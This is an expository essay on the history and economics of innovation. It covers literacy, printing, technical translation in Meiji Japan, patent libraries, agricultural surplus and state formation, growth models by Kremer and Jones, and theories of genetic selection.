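The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis argued that the few who could read had reason to keep literacy rare. Egyptian scribes and priests spent years learning a complex script, and their power depended on a skill that others lacked. Innis called this a monopoly of knowledge and thought such monopolies gradually suppressed new ways of thinking. If he was right, writing could preserve existing knowledge while reducing the number of people able to add to it.

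The skill was not always so exclusive. Spanish chroniclers described khipu-makers as high-ranking men, but *Stable isotope evidence for the participation of commoners in Inka khipu production* (Hyland, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analysed a khipu whose main cord was human hair, probably the maker's own. The chemistry of the hair indicated a diet of tubers and greens with little meat or maize, typical of a commoner. This is only one khipu, though there is also evidence that women made them.

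Low literacy limits what writing could have contributed, but even a few writers can make a difference. In the model with 10 new ideas per generation, suppose that people forget a tenth of unwritten ideas and a hundredth of written ones each generation. If scribes write down 1% of new ideas, the stock of ideas settles at 109, compared with 100 without writing. If they write down 10%, it settles at 190. But this assumes that scribes record useful techniques and that someone who needs them can read or hear them. Early scribes mostly recorded goods and rations. Craftsmen taught apprentices by showing them, and most continued to do so until long after printing was invented.

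### Techniques lost despite writing

Written records preserve knowledge only while someone can read them. The last dated cuneiform text is from AD 75, and the last dated hieroglyphic inscription is from AD 394. Knowledge of both scripts then died out, and scholars deciphered them only in the nineteenth century. People also forgot how to read khipus after the Spanish conquest. In the forgetting model, people lose a small share of their ideas each generation, but when the last reader of a script dies, everything recorded only in that script is lost at once.

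People can also lose a technique while they still have a readable account of it. In 1747 James Lind, a British naval surgeon, gave sailors with scurvy different treatments and found that oranges and lemons worked best. He published the result in 1753, and from the 1790s lemon juice nearly eliminated the disease from the Royal Navy. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, whose juice contains much less vitamin C. Scurvy later broke out on polar expeditions, and some doctors blamed tainted meat. They could still read Lind's book, but nobody yet knew about vitamin C, so they couldn't tell why one fruit worked better than another.

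Modern record-keeping doesn't always preserve a technique. In the 1980s, American factories made a secret material called Fogbank for nuclear warheads. When the government needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and most of the people who knew how to make it had left. Those workers had tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practicing beside someone who has it and find hard to write down. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the new material was faulty. They eventually discovered that modern cleaning methods removed an impurity that the material needed. The original workers could not have recorded or taught this, because they hadn't known that the impurity mattered.

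## Cheap copying: printing, technical manuals and libraries

If only one copy of a good record exists, it can be lost to fire or rot, and only people who can travel to it can learn from it. Writing gave people lasting records, but copies remained expensive for thousands of years. In Europe, their price fell sharply after about 1450.

### What extra copies are worth

Suppose each copy of a book has a chance q of disappearing over some long period, independently of the others. If there are n copies, the chance that all of them disappear is q^n, so the chance that at least one survives is 1 − q^n.

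| Chance of losing each copy | 1 copy | 10 copies | 500 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | almost certain |
| 90% | 10% | 65% | almost certain |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 99.3% |

Ten copies help a book greatly when losses are moderate, but not when they are severe. Five hundred copies, a typical print run around 1500, protect it against almost anything that destroys copies one at a time, but not against dangers that threaten every copy at once, such as a ban or the death of the language. If such a disaster has a 5% chance of happening, no number of copies can raise the book's chance of survival above 95%.

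Readers can also compare copies to find mistakes. If three scribes each miscopy 1% of the words at random, two or more will miscopy the same word only about 0.03% of the time, so the wording found in most copies is usually right. Printed copies of one edition have the same mistakes, but a reader who finds one can tell the printer, who can correct it in the next edition.

In the forgetting model, extra copies lower the share of ideas that people lose. They also let more people use an idea at the same time than a single well-guarded manuscript would.

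### Books before and after Gutenberg

Around 1450, Johannes Gutenberg began printing in Mainz, Germany, with movable metal type, small cast letters that a printer could arrange into a page, ink and reuse. Copying a Bible by hand had taken one man about a year, according to Boston University's *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024). Gutenberg printed about 200 copies of his Bible.

Buringh and Van Zanden's *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (2009) estimated how many books Western Europe produced in each century. The table gives some of their figures, reproduced in Tentotwo's *European Output of Printed Books ca. 1450–1800* (2011).

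| Century | Manuscripts | Printed books |
|---|---|---|
| 6th | 14,000 | none |
| 9th | 200,000 | none |
| 12th | 770,000 | none |
| 14th | 2.7 million | none |
| 15th | 5.0 million | 12.6 million |
| 16th | very few | 217 million |
| 17th | very few | 532 million |
| 18th | very few | 984 million |

The manuscript figures are rough. Buringh's *Medieval Manuscript Production in the Latin West* calculates them from the number of surviving manuscripts and an estimate of how many were lost. A small error in the loss rate can change the total greatly. If 2% of manuscripts survived instead of 4%, there were twice as many originals. For printed books, Buringh and Van Zanden counted the editions in library catalogues and multiplied them by typical print runs. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* considers these figures sounder but probably too low, because they leave out editions of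 which no copy survives.

Manuscript output had nearly doubled each century on average, as first monasteries and then universities and laypeople wanted more books. Total book output then rose twelvefold between the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. It grew only 2.4-fold in the seventeenth century and 1.8-fold in the eighteenth, when it was growing no faster than in the Middle Ages, though from a far higher level.

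Book prices fell by about two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, and Dutch books cost about a fifth as much in 1550 as in 1460. The economic historian Gregory Clark found that English book prices fell by 75% between 1450 and 1530 and then changed little until the late 1700s, although he had only 32 prices from before 1450. Printing technology also hardly changed between 1500 and 1800.

### Did printing make cities grow?

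Economists have found no rise in productivity across Europe that they can attribute to the printing press. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) looked for its effects in individual cities instead. By 1500, printers had set up presses in 205 cities. Books were expensive to transport because they were heavy and easily damaged by damp, so people in these cities had much better access to them. Transport and insurance for 21 books sent from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days.

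Dittmar thinks printing helped cities mainly through commerce. The first known printed mathematics book, published in Treviso in 1478, taught arithmetic to young men going into trade. Hundreds of merchants' manuals followed, with lessons in bookkeeping, exchange rates and interest. Cities that used these skills well could pay more and attract migrants.

Dittmar found that cities with early presses grew about 20 percentage points more between 1500 and 1600 than cities without them. The gap was much the same after accounting for city size, ports, rivers, universities and political institutions. In the century before 1500, the same cities had no clear growth advantage.

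Printers may still have chosen cities with good prospects, so Dittmar used distance from Mainz to separate the effect of the press from that of the city's prospects. Casting good type required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony, which printers kept secret. Most early printers had learned the trade from Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices, and they were more likely to settle in cities near Mainz. If being near Mainz helped a city grow only by making a press more likely, Dittmar could use the growth of nearby cities to estimate how much a press contributed.

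Each 2.7-fold increase in distance lowered a city's chance of having an early press by 6 percentage points and its growth by about 0.03 on a logarithmic scale. Dittmar divides the second number by the first, using unrounded figures, and estimates the effect of a press at 0.58. This implies that a city with a press ended the century nearly 80% larger than it would have been without one.

This estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost no effect to a tripling in size. Dittmar repeated the calculation with distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and found no significant effect for any of them. This gives only mild support to the Mainz result. The estimate for Paris was −14, an absurd value that suggests distance from Paris hardly predicted where presses went, so that calculation could not have detected an effect.

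The gains were also uneven. The estimated advantage was enough to make a port four times as large, but only 16 of the ports compared had early presses. Among the 67 inland cities with presses, it was about 10% and could have been due to chance. By 1800 the simple gap between cities with and without early presses had shrunk to 7 points, although it was about 30 points after adjusting for other differences between them.

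A larger difficulty is that deaths outnumbered births in cities, so they grew by attracting people from elsewhere. Printing cities may have grown partly by drawing people away from other cities. The results make it likely that printing helped some trading cities, but they don't show that it sped up invention in Europe as a whole. English productivity did not begin to rise until about 1600, a century and a half after Gutenberg.

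### How Japan translated the Industrial Revolution

Japan provides a closer test of whether technical books improve technology. It opened to trade with the West in 1858, and in 1868 a new government took power in the name of Emperor Meiji and set out to acquire Western knowledge. In 1883, about 80% of Japanese exports were still unprocessed goods such as raw materials, but by 1896 the share of manufactured goods had tripled.

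Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, argue that Japanese entrepreneurs could at last read how to make goods. They searched library catalogues for books in 33 languages on technology, industry, agriculture and commerce. In 1870, 84% of these technical books were in English, French, German or Italian, and 71 books were in Arabic. Japan's national library had 706 technical books in Japanese published by 1880, and 2,823 published by 1890.

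Translators first had to create the vocabulary. Japanese had no words for many Western machines, and a reader could make little sense of a book full of foreign terms spelled out by sound. Government translators made new words by combining Chinese characters that educated readers already knew, such as "electric" and "message" for "telegraph". The government published a small English–Japanese dictionary in 1862, and a much larger one with many technical terms appeared in 1871. The number of new Japanese words rose from about 100 a year to more than 1,000.

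An earlier project shows how slow the work could be without a dictionary. A lord who wanted to build a cotton mill had an English book on spinning, but his adviser read Dutch. Translating the book into Dutch took a year.

Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations that rivals could paraphrase. Juhász and colleagues found that 74% of the people they could identify as translators of technical books between 1870 and 1885 worked for the government.

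To find out which industries had most to learn, the researchers compared two sets of English texts: 460 technical manuals, sorted by industry, and summaries of British patents from 1780 to 1852. They represented each set as a list of how often it used each word or pair of words, giving less weight to terms that appeared everywhere. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists:

relevance = (P·M) / (|P| |M|)

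P is the list for the patents and M is the list for an industry's manuals. The result is 0 if the texts have no terms in common and 1 if they use the same terms in the same proportions. Textile yarn had the highest score, 0.146, and lead had the lowest, 0.007. Because the measure uses no Japanese texts, it doesn't depend on which books the Japanese chose to translate.

From the early 1880s to the years just before 1910, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster in a Japanese industry whose relevance score was one standard deviation higher, and productivity grew 1.2 points a year faster. The timing is also consistent with the translations having helped. From 1875 to 1880, before most of them were made, exports grew more slowly in the more relevant industries than in others. The more relevant industries' advantage became clear only in the 1890s.

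Outside Japan, these industries did best in countries that already had plenty of technical books. In countries where most people did not speak one of the four leading languages, a higher score went with export growth 7 points slower. Where most people did speak one, the figure was 7.8 points better, so having the books seems to have removed a disadvantage. In Japan, having them went with a large gain.

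The case is strong but incomplete. Juhász and colleagues inferred productivity from exports using a trade model, rather than measuring it in factories. Schooling also spread at about the same time as the books. The share of boys in elementary school rose from 58% in 1879 to 91% in 1890, and better-educated workers may have helped most in the industries with the most new technology. Foreign instructors had also been training Japanese engineers since the 1870s. The researchers think readers needed both the schooling and the training to use the books, which is plausible but makes the effect of the books alone hard to isolate. Japan was also mostly adopting techniques invented elsewhere, so its growth doesn't show that books speed up invention.

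### What happens when a library opens

Studies of American libraries measure invention more directly, by counting patents. Patents describe inventions in detail, but before the internet few people could search them all without travelling to Washington. By 1975 only 20 libraries outside the city held the collection. The patent office then began adding libraries, and by 1997 every state had at least one with the collection.

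Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, compared areas around the new patent libraries with areas in the same state around similar libraries that held other government documents. After a patent library opened, patenting within 15 miles rose by 8–20% relative to the comparison areas. The paper's preferred estimate is 18%, or about 3.2 more patents a year for every 100,000 people. The effect was much weaker more than 50 miles away, too far for most people to visit regularly.

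Libraries applied to join the scheme, and some may have done so because local inventors were becoming more active. However, patenting had followed similar trends in both groups of areas beforehand. The pattern of the increase also suggests that people were learning from what they read. The increase was greatest in chemistry, where patents tend to give the most useful information, and came mainly from patents containing words that were new to the area but already used elsewhere in the country. The additional patents were no worse in quality than earlier ones.

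General libraries also increased patenting. Between 1883 and 1919 the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie paid for more than 1,500 public libraries in the United States. Berkes and Nencka (2020), in *Knowledge Access*, compared the towns that built them with towns that qualified and applied for a grant but never built a library. Patenting rose by 7–11% in the towns with libraries. Both groups had wanted a library, which makes the comparison more useful, but whatever stopped some towns from building one might also have affected their inventors.

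These are good reasons to think that easier access to knowledge produces more inventions. But the gains are modest, and each library raised local patenting to a higher level without making it accelerate.

### Why industrial growth did not fade

The economic historian Joel Mokyr assigns a larger role to people's access to knowledge. In *The Gifts of Athena* (2002), he distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing why it works. Before the eighteenth century, people often found a useful technique, such as treating scurvy with lemons, without understanding why it worked. They had little idea how to improve it or what else to try, so bursts of invention tended to die out.

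Mokyr argues that this changed during what he calls the Industrial Enlightenment. Scientific societies, encyclopedias, manuals and public lectures brought people who understood nature into contact with people who made things. A manufacturer with a problem could more easily find out what others already knew, and a scientist could learn which problems manufacturers faced. Each invention was then more likely to lead to another, so growth continued after the first inventions of the Industrial Revolution.

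The idea equation can represent part of this argument. Suppose that inventors can find and use only a share s of existing technology. Replacing A with sA on the right-hand side gives:

dA/dt = g·s^φ·N^λ·A^φ

If φ is 0.5, making four times as much knowledge accessible doubles the rate of invention. But s cannot exceed 1, so better access cannot speed up growth forever. It may still prevent a slowdown, because s falls as knowledge accumulates and becomes harder to search, unless indexes, libraries and other tools improve too. Mokyr's claim that better understanding helped each invention lead to more new ones is stronger, because it implies a higher φ.

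The library studies support the claim that access to knowledge matters, and the Japanese study supports it for the spread of industrial techniques. None of these studies tests whether British growth would have faded without that access. Mokyr ranks the printing press among the most important inventions for reducing access costs but, as Dittmar notes, thinks its effect on the whole economy was small.

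### Printing without an industrial revolution

East Asia had printing centuries before Europe but did not industrialize first, which suggests that cheap copying was not enough to produce industrial growth. People there were printing from carved wooden blocks before the Tang dynasty ended in 907, and Chinese printers had movable type by the eleventh century. The oldest surviving book printed with movable metal type is a Korean Buddhist text from 1377, several decades before Gutenberg's Bible. Chinese printers mostly kept using wooden blocks, which suited a script with thousands of characters and let them print more copies whenever buyers wanted them.

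The subject of books may matter more than their number. Juhász and colleagues found very few technical books in Chinese in 1870, although Chinese libraries had large collections on other subjects. Japan also had printers and readers long before it industrialized, but it translated only eight Western technical books between 1500 and 1860. By 1900 it had translated 608.

This reply is only partly convincing because the comparison of languages covers books published after 1800 and so misses older Chinese works. In 1313, more than four centuries before Britain's cotton mills, the official Wang Zhen completed a treatise on farming that gave readers a description of a water-powered machine for spinning hemp, but no industrial revolution followed.

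China's later history also shows that technical books are not enough. It had about 1,000 of them in 1950 and more than 30,000 by the early 1960s, but its economic growth did not pick up until after 1976. Juhász and colleagues blame the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, two disastrous campaigns under Mao Zedong. They conclude that access to technical knowledge is necessary for industrial growth but not sufficient. The evidence that it is necessary is much weaker than the evidence that it is not sufficient, since Japan is the only country where they tested whether a sudden supply of technical books changed which industries grew.

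### Skills that moved with people

Much craft skill was tacit. A master spinner could show an apprentice how to work the yarn but could not describe every movement of the hands. The historian Carlo Cipolla argued that industrial techniques in early modern Europe spread mainly when skilled workers moved. Dittmar accepts this and thinks print probably helped industry less than it helped commerce.

German printers carried printing itself across Europe before anyone is known to have published instructions for casting type. The first known instructions appeared in 1540, about ninety years after Gutenberg began. Secrecy partly explains the delay, but printers also needed skill with ink, metal and the press that a manual could not easily teach.

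The Japanese government paid for training as well as books. One of its purchasing agents had advised that every "dead machine" from abroad should come with a live one, meaning an instructor. The government hired about 2,400 foreigners, who provided more than 9,500 person-years of training. Their pay made up about 2% of government spending in 1876. The government also sent students and officials abroad to see factories at work.

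A printer can make 500 copies of a manual in the time it takes to train one apprentice, but nobody can copy a craftsman's skill the way they can copy a trained AI model. Books therefore helped most where people already had enough skill to use them. In the 1890s, Japanese cotton mills that employed at least one college-trained engineer were more productive than mills without one. At Japan's leading engineering college, students read British manuals and spent long periods working in mines and companies.

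## Economic surplus and people freed to invent

People who must find their own food rarely have time to read manuals or train as engineers. A society can free some of its members for such work only if the others produce a surplus. In the classic account, farming created this surplus, which fed specialists, who then invented new technology.

### Childe's first specialists

This account draws most on the work of the Australian archaeologist V. Gordon Childe. *The Urban Revolution* (Childe, 1950) describes early farming villages of 200 to 400 people in which almost everyone had to help obtain food. Even experts practiced their craft only part-time. Among the Ona of Tierra del Fuego, a skilled maker of arrowheads still spent most of his time hunting. If a village could feed a craftsman for only a week or so each year, he had to travel from village to village to live by his craft.

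About 5,000 years ago, irrigated farming along the Nile, the Tigris and Euphrates, and the Indus began to produce enough food to support specialists who stayed in one place. Farmers handed over their small surpluses as a tithe or tax to a god or king. The temple and royal granaries fed craftsmen, merchants, priests and officials in cities of perhaps 7,000 to 20,000 people. Childe thought the "leisured clerks" among them developed arithmetic, geometry and astronomy.

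In *Man Makes Himself*, Childe (1966, first published in 1936) gives the example of Amenemhat, an Egyptian official of the sixteenth century BC. Egyptians divided the night into twelve equal parts, which were longer in winter than in summer, so their water clocks needed several outlets. According to his epitaph, Amenemhat found the ratio between the lengths of winter and summer nights in earlier writings and built a clock with a single outlet that worked all year. Measuring time was not his job, so Childe supposed that he experimented in his leisure hours.

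The weak step in this argument is the claim that having more specialists led to more invention. Childe himself lists the plough, the wheel, the sailing boat and metalworking among the advances that made the Old World surplus possible, so people must have invented them before there were cities full of specialists. Rulers, priests and officials also took a large share of the surplus, and most of them had little reason to improve a plough. Egyptian farmers kept using stone and wooden tools after city craftsmen had metal ones.

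### Raising the share of inventors

If s is the share of people who are free to invent, the idea equation becomes:

dA/dt = g·(s·N)^λ·A^φ

Suppose that the share of people who can invent, s, is 1% in a population, N, of 100 million, so there are one million inventors. Raising s to 5% gives a one-time fivefold increase in research effort, to five million inventors. If s instead stays at 1% and the population grows by 1% a year, the number of inventors reaches five million after 162 years, 25 million after 323 and 125 million after 485. Matching the last figure with a fixed population of 100 million would require s to reach 125%, which is impossible, whereas N can in principle keep growing. Rich countries have kept technology improving partly by raising s as each advance has taken more research effort, but s must eventually stop rising.

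A single rise in s can still make growth take off much sooner. In Kremer's simple model, the growth rate is proportional to the number of inventors, so a fivefold rise in s makes growth five times faster at any given population. The earlier example of hyperbolic growth started at 2% a year and reached infinity after 50 years. If it started at 10%, it would take only 10 years. Surplus could therefore have made the acceleration happen much earlier, even if something else, such as population, kept it going.

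### How population growth eats the surplus

In a Malthusian economy, better farming does not produce a lasting surplus. Imagine a valley where 1,000 farmers grow 1,000 rations of food a year, just enough to feed themselves. A new technique raises the harvest to 1,100 rations, enough to feed 100 specialists as well. But if families respond by raising more children, the population grows until nothing is left over. With α at two-thirds, as before, this happens when 1,331 people grow and eat 1,331 rations.

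A surplus can last if someone takes it before it feeds more children. The table shows what happens in the original valley if a ruler takes a fixed share of every harvest and the population adjusts until the remaining farmers have one ration each.

| Share of harvest taken | Farmers | People fed from taxes | Total population |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 10% | 729 | 81 | 810 |
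| 20% | 512 | 128 | 640 |
| one-third | 296 | 148 | 444 |
| 50% | 125 | 125 | 250 |

When there are fewer farmers, each has more land and grows more than one ration, and the ruler takes the surplus as tax. Once the tax rate passes one-third, raising it further reduces even the number of people who live on taxes.

Taxation therefore raises s but lowers N, so if farmers also invent, some of their ideas are lost. At a tax of 20%, the valley loses 488 farmers and gains 128 people free from farming. If the number of ideas is proportional to the number of people, those 128 would have to be almost four times as inventive as farmers to make up for the loss. The loss is smaller if the ruler also protects farmers from bandits, because more of them survive.

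A surplus can also last for a while because population adjusts slowly. If the untaxed valley's population can grow by at most 1% a year, it takes at least 29 years to reach 1,331 after the new technique arrives, and people have food to spare until then. The surplus becomes permanent only if technology keeps improving too fast for population to catch up. No society is known to have sustained that before the industrial era, so early specialists probably depended mainly on taxes.

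### Grain is easier to tax than cassava

If taxes created the surplus, rulers should have appeared where food was easy to seize. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022) argue in *The Origin of the State* that this is why states arose where people farmed cereals. Farmers harvest grain at one time of year and have to store it until the next harvest, so a tax collector knows when to come and can carry it away. Cassava, a starchy root, can stay in the ground until it is needed, and it rots soon after harvest. A society that grows plenty of cassava may therefore have no food that a distant ruler can collect.

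To test this, Mayshar and colleagues used a database of more than 1,200 preindustrial societies described by anthropologists. It ranks political hierarchy on five levels, from no authority above the local community to a large state. Societies that mainly grew cereals ranked 0.7 levels higher on average than others. But rulers may have made people grow cereals, so the researchers also predicted each society's main crop from its climate, by comparing the calories a hectare could yield from cereals with those from roots and tubers. Using this prediction, they found that growing cereals raised hierarchy by more than one level, as much as the step from a large chiefdom to a state. The overall productivity of the land made no clear difference, and societies that grew roots or tubers had about as little hierarchy as those that did not farm.

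Most of these descriptions date from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, long after the first states. To study earlier times, Mayshar and colleagues mapped where the wild relatives of modern crops grow. They divided the Old World into squares measuring one degree of latitude by one of longitude and looked for cities founded before AD 400. Such cities appear in 21% of the squares with wild cereals but no wild roots or tubers, and in 1.3% of the others. In most versions of the test, places with both kinds of plant had no more cities than places with neither, perhaps because farmers who had a choice preferred crops that were hard to take from them.

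The movement of crops across the Atlantic after 1492 is a better test because it changed what the same places could grow. Before then, maize was the only major cereal in the Americas, which also had potatoes, sweet potatoes and cassava. The Old World had the other major cereals, but yams were its only major root or tuber crop. Mayshar and colleagues followed 151 present-day countries from 1000 to 1950. Political hierarchy tended to increase where the new crops increased the advantage of cereals over roots and tubers, but higher land productivity alone had no clear effect. The countries had followed similar paths before 1500. European conquest happened at the same time, but leaving out colonies reduced the effect by only about a third.

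These tests make it unlikely that productive land alone was enough to create a state. They are less decisive about why cereals mattered. People may have needed a leader to share out stored grain, or the grain may have encouraged trade, which benefits from law and order. Land that suits cereals also tends to be productive in general, so the effects of cereals and productivity are difficult to separate. The tests also don't measure invention, and a state can feed many tax collectors and soldiers without freeing anyone to improve technology.

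A newer study supports the link between grain and taxes. In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) modelled how related societies changed as they branched from common ancestors. Their summary, *The real reason states first emerged thousands of years ago*, reports that grain farming consistently predicted the later appearance of states and taxes, while intensive farming with irrigation and fertilizer was as likely to result from a state as to cause one. This counts against Childe's view that irrigation came first. Writing also seems to have appeared mostly in societies that already raised taxes, as one would expect of a bookkeeping tool. But some of the samples were small, and the conclusions about cause depend on the model's assumptions.

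### Does poverty make people less inventive?

Surplus might also help without creating a separate class of inventors, if people simply have more ideas when they are better off. Kremer considered this because some poor countries with large populations, such as India and China at the time, produced little new technology. He let each person's productivity as an inventor rise with income per person, y:

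g = k·y^δ

Here k is a constant and δ measures how strongly inventiveness depends on income. (It has nothing to do with the δ in the forgetting model.) A larger population now has two opposite effects. There are more people to invent, but each has less land, so each is poorer and less inventive. With technology held fixed, income is proportional to P^(−(1−α)), which gives:

growth rate of technology ∝ P^(1 − (1−α)δ)

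Crowding reduces invention if δ is above 1/(1−α). Kremer puts 1−α, the share of output that goes to land, at about one-third, because landlords usually took less than half the crop from tenants who paid in produce. At that value, crowding reduces invention only if inventiveness rises faster than the cube of income. The table shows the effect of doubling the population, which cuts income per person by 21%.

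| δ | Ideas per person | Total ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 2 times as many |
| 1 | 21% fewer | 1.6 times as many |
| 3 | 50% fewer | unchanged |
| 4 | 60% fewer | 21% fewer |

If people can also build up capital, such as tools and buildings, a larger population lowers income by less. In Kremer's example with a land share of 10%, inventiveness would have to rise faster than the seventh power of income for a larger population to reduce invention.

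Even a very high δ would not stop population and invention from reinforcing each other in the long run. Over that period population grows because technology has improved, so income stays level and each person remains as inventive as before. The condition on δ matters when population rises for some other reason, such as a policy that encourages large families. Of two countries with the same technology, the more populous one can therefore invent less, although the link between population and invention over thousands of years is positive.

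### From faster technology to schooling

When technology improves faster than population can keep up, people can still spend the gains on larger families. Oded Galor and David Weil, in *Population, Technology, and Growth* (1998), explain why they eventually stopped doing so. In their model, as in Kremer's, a larger population speeds up technological change. When techniques change quickly, skills learned from one's parents go out of date, and schooling becomes more valuable because it helps people adapt. Parents then educate their children more, and they have fewer because each child takes more resources to raise.

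Suppose each parent can give 24% of their time to children, and raising a child without schooling takes 12%. Each parent then has two children, and the population doubles every generation. If schooling takes another 12% per child, each parent has only one child, and the population stops growing. Educated workers improve technology faster, which makes schooling even more valuable to the next generation.

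When technology speeds up, population growth rises before it falls, as it did in reality. Poor parents have to spend most of their time earning enough to live on, so higher wages at first let them raise more children. In the idea equation, schooling raises g, while smaller families slow the growth of N. Schooling, like s, has a limit, because nobody can study for a whole lifetime and still have time to invent.

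The chain fits the broad sequence of events better than it fits the history of some countries. French birth rates began to fall in the late eighteenth century, before France industrialized, so faster technology is unlikely to have caused the fall there. Galor and Omer Moav later added natural selection to the account, proposing that it had favoured parents who invested more in each child.

### How much did rewarding inventors contribute?

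In *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, Jones (2001) used a simulation to estimate how much of the acceleration came from population, past ideas and the share of output that rewards inventors. That share depends on institutions such as patents, prizes and secure property rights. In the model, people move between ordinary work and invention until both pay the same, so the share of output that goes to inventors equals the share of workers who invent, which is s in the extended idea equation.

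Jones set λ at 0.75, to allow for duplicated work, and φ at 0.5. The table gives his results as multiples of their values in the first period. Multiplying the three effects gives roughly the number of new ideas per year.

| Period | Effect of inventors' share | Effect of population | Effect of past ideas | New ideas per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000–10,000 BC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5000 BC–AD 1 | 27 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 39 |
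| AD 1–1000 | 7 | 19 | 2.0 | 267 |
| 1500–1900 | 39 | 38 | 2.6 | 3,834 |
| 1900–2000 | 245 | 108 | 4.2 | 110,467 |

By the twentieth century, people were producing about 110,000 times as many ideas per year as in the first period. Growth in inventors' share of the population accounts for a factor of 245, population growth for 108, and the accumulation of past ideas for only about 4. Before 1900, the share of inventors and the size of the population contributed about equally. The share then rose from 0.4% in the nineteenth century to 5% in the twentieth.

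Jones assumed the 5% share for the twentieth century, a little above the 3% or so of output that rich countries spent on formal research, and calculated the earlier shares that would make the simulated population match Kremer's figures. Anything else that helped people invent, such as printing, cheap post or better schools, would therefore show up as a larger reward for inventors. The factor of 245 measures what population and past ideas leave unexplained, and the errors in the ancient population estimates carry over into it.

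With φ near 1, matching the population data would require inventors to have received as much as 5% of output around 5000 BC. Jones found this implausible, which is partly why he chose a φ of 0.5.

Jones concludes that some industrial revolution was inevitable, at least with parameter values like his. Even when he fixed the inventors' share at 0.5% throughout, the simulation produced thousands of years of slow growth followed by a rapid rise in income. This happens because new ideas eventually raise income faster than crowding on limited land lowers it. If population grows by 1% a year, technology eventually grows by λ/(1−φ) = 1.5%, while crowding lowers income by 1−α, or a third of a percent, so income per person rises by about 1.2%. People can escape the Malthusian economy if λ/(1−φ) is greater than 1−α, which for φ below 1 is also the condition for population growth to accelerate in the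 loop.

The timing of the industrial revolution in Jones's simulation depended heavily on the reward for inventing. When he kept the inventors' share at its nineteenth-century level, the revolution came more than 300 years later. This figure is rough, because the simulation's dates are inaccurate. Even with the higher share, population growth peaks in 2025, about sixty years too late, and the world has more than 25 billion people by 2100, well over twice the peak the United Nations now expects.

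## Natural selection on human genes as an explanation

Jones's simulation assumes that, given the same knowledge and rewards, people in 25,000 BC were as good at inventing as people are today. Kremer's population series starts much earlier, before *Homo sapiens* existed. Collins (2011), in *More people, more ideas*, asks how much of the acceleration in that series came from population growth and how much from people becoming more inventive. In the idea equation, natural selection could have raised g, the productivity of each mind.

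### A late change in the brain?

People with modern skeletons lived in Africa well over 100,000 years ago, but art, ornaments and varied toolkits became common much later. To explain the delay, the archaeologist Richard Klein proposed that the brain changed in Africa between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago (Klein 1995). In a later paper, excerpted by MIT OpenCourseWare, he called modern behaviour and the spread of modern humans "coproducts of a selectively advantageous genetic mutation."

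Fossils can hardly test this idea, because Klein thought the brain's organization had changed rather than its size, and he acknowledged that skulls provide little evidence of organization. He also listed as objections archaeological evidence that some Neanderthals behaved in fully modern ways and that some Africans did so more than 90,000 years ago.

The archaeologists Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks took up the second objection in 2000. They argued that blades, pigments, bone tools and long-distance exchange appeared in Africa one by one, in different places, over more than 200,000 years. The change looks more sudden in Europe, where newcomers replaced the Neanderthals. According to American Scientist's *Refuting a Myth About Human Origins*, the division of early *Homo sapiens* into "archaic" and "modern" people developed as archaeology spread from Europe to other regions.

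The long gap after the early ornaments at Blombos Cave is also hard for Klein to explain, since a population can lose a custom but would not lose a useful gene and regain it tens of thousands of years later. Project Syndicate's *did humans invent modernity* raises a problem for the view that modern behaviour came with the modern body. If it had, African sites between 200,000 and 100,000 years old should contain plenty of ornaments, burials and complex tools. Klein's later mutation could account for their scarcity, but so could a slow build-up of knowledge.

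Genetic evidence is harder to reconcile with Klein's hypothesis. If a single new mutation had spread to everyone about 50,000 years ago, all living people would have inherited the DNA around it from one person who lived at about that time. The geneticist David Reich reported in 2018 that his group had searched the genome for such a stretch of DNA. Apart from mitochondrial DNA and the Y chromosome, they found none that all living people inherited from a shared ancestor within the past 320,000 years or so. A single new mutation now looks very unlikely, though older gene variants could still have become more common 50,000 years ago.

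Culture can produce a burst of new tools without a new kind of brain. *Game-Changing Innovations* presents a model in which abrupt bursts occur because some inventions change how quickly later ones accumulate.

### More people, more mutations

In Kremer's model, a larger population has more ideas. A larger population also carries more mutations, and *Recent acceleration of human adaptive evolution* (2007), by John Hawks, Gregory Cochran, Henry Harpending and two colleagues, argues that population growth therefore sped up natural selection. In *our new paper on why human evolution accelerated*, Hawks compares this to livestock breeding, in which it is best to choose from the largest possible herd.

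Suppose a change to one particular letter of DNA would give its carriers a 1% advantage. Copying errors affect each letter about once in 100 million copies. In a population of 10,000, with two copies per person, the letter changes about once in 5,000 generations. Even helpful mutations usually disappear by chance, and only about one in fifty with this advantage survives. A successful one therefore arises about once in 250,000 generations, or six million years. In a population of 10 million, one arises about every 250 generations, or 6,000 years.

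Hawks and his colleagues looked for signs of this in 3.9 million common genetic variants in living people. When a variant spreads quickly, the DNA around it spreads too, so many people share the same long stretch. Reshuffling in each generation gradually breaks up these stretches, so their length indicates how recently selection acted. They concluded that selection had sped up greatly in the past 40,000 years. If selection had always been fast enough to produce so many recent variants, people today would have at most a tenth of their actual genetic variety. According to Mattmiller (2007), Hawks estimated that selection over the past 5,000 years was about 100 times faster than in any other period.

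Cochran and Harpending took the argument further in *The 10,000 Year Explosion* (2009). They suggested that farming and life under states favoured traits such as patience and self-control, and that the spread of these traits helped produce later economic growth.

The theory explains why new mutations became more frequent, but each one still has to spread. Under the simplest model, a mutation with a 5% advantage, which is large, takes about 340 generations, or 8,500 years, to spread from a single copy in a population of 10 million to half of all copies of the gene. Mutations that arose after farming began therefore could not have contributed much to the industrial era unless their advantage was very large. Selection on variants that were already common could have worked much faster.

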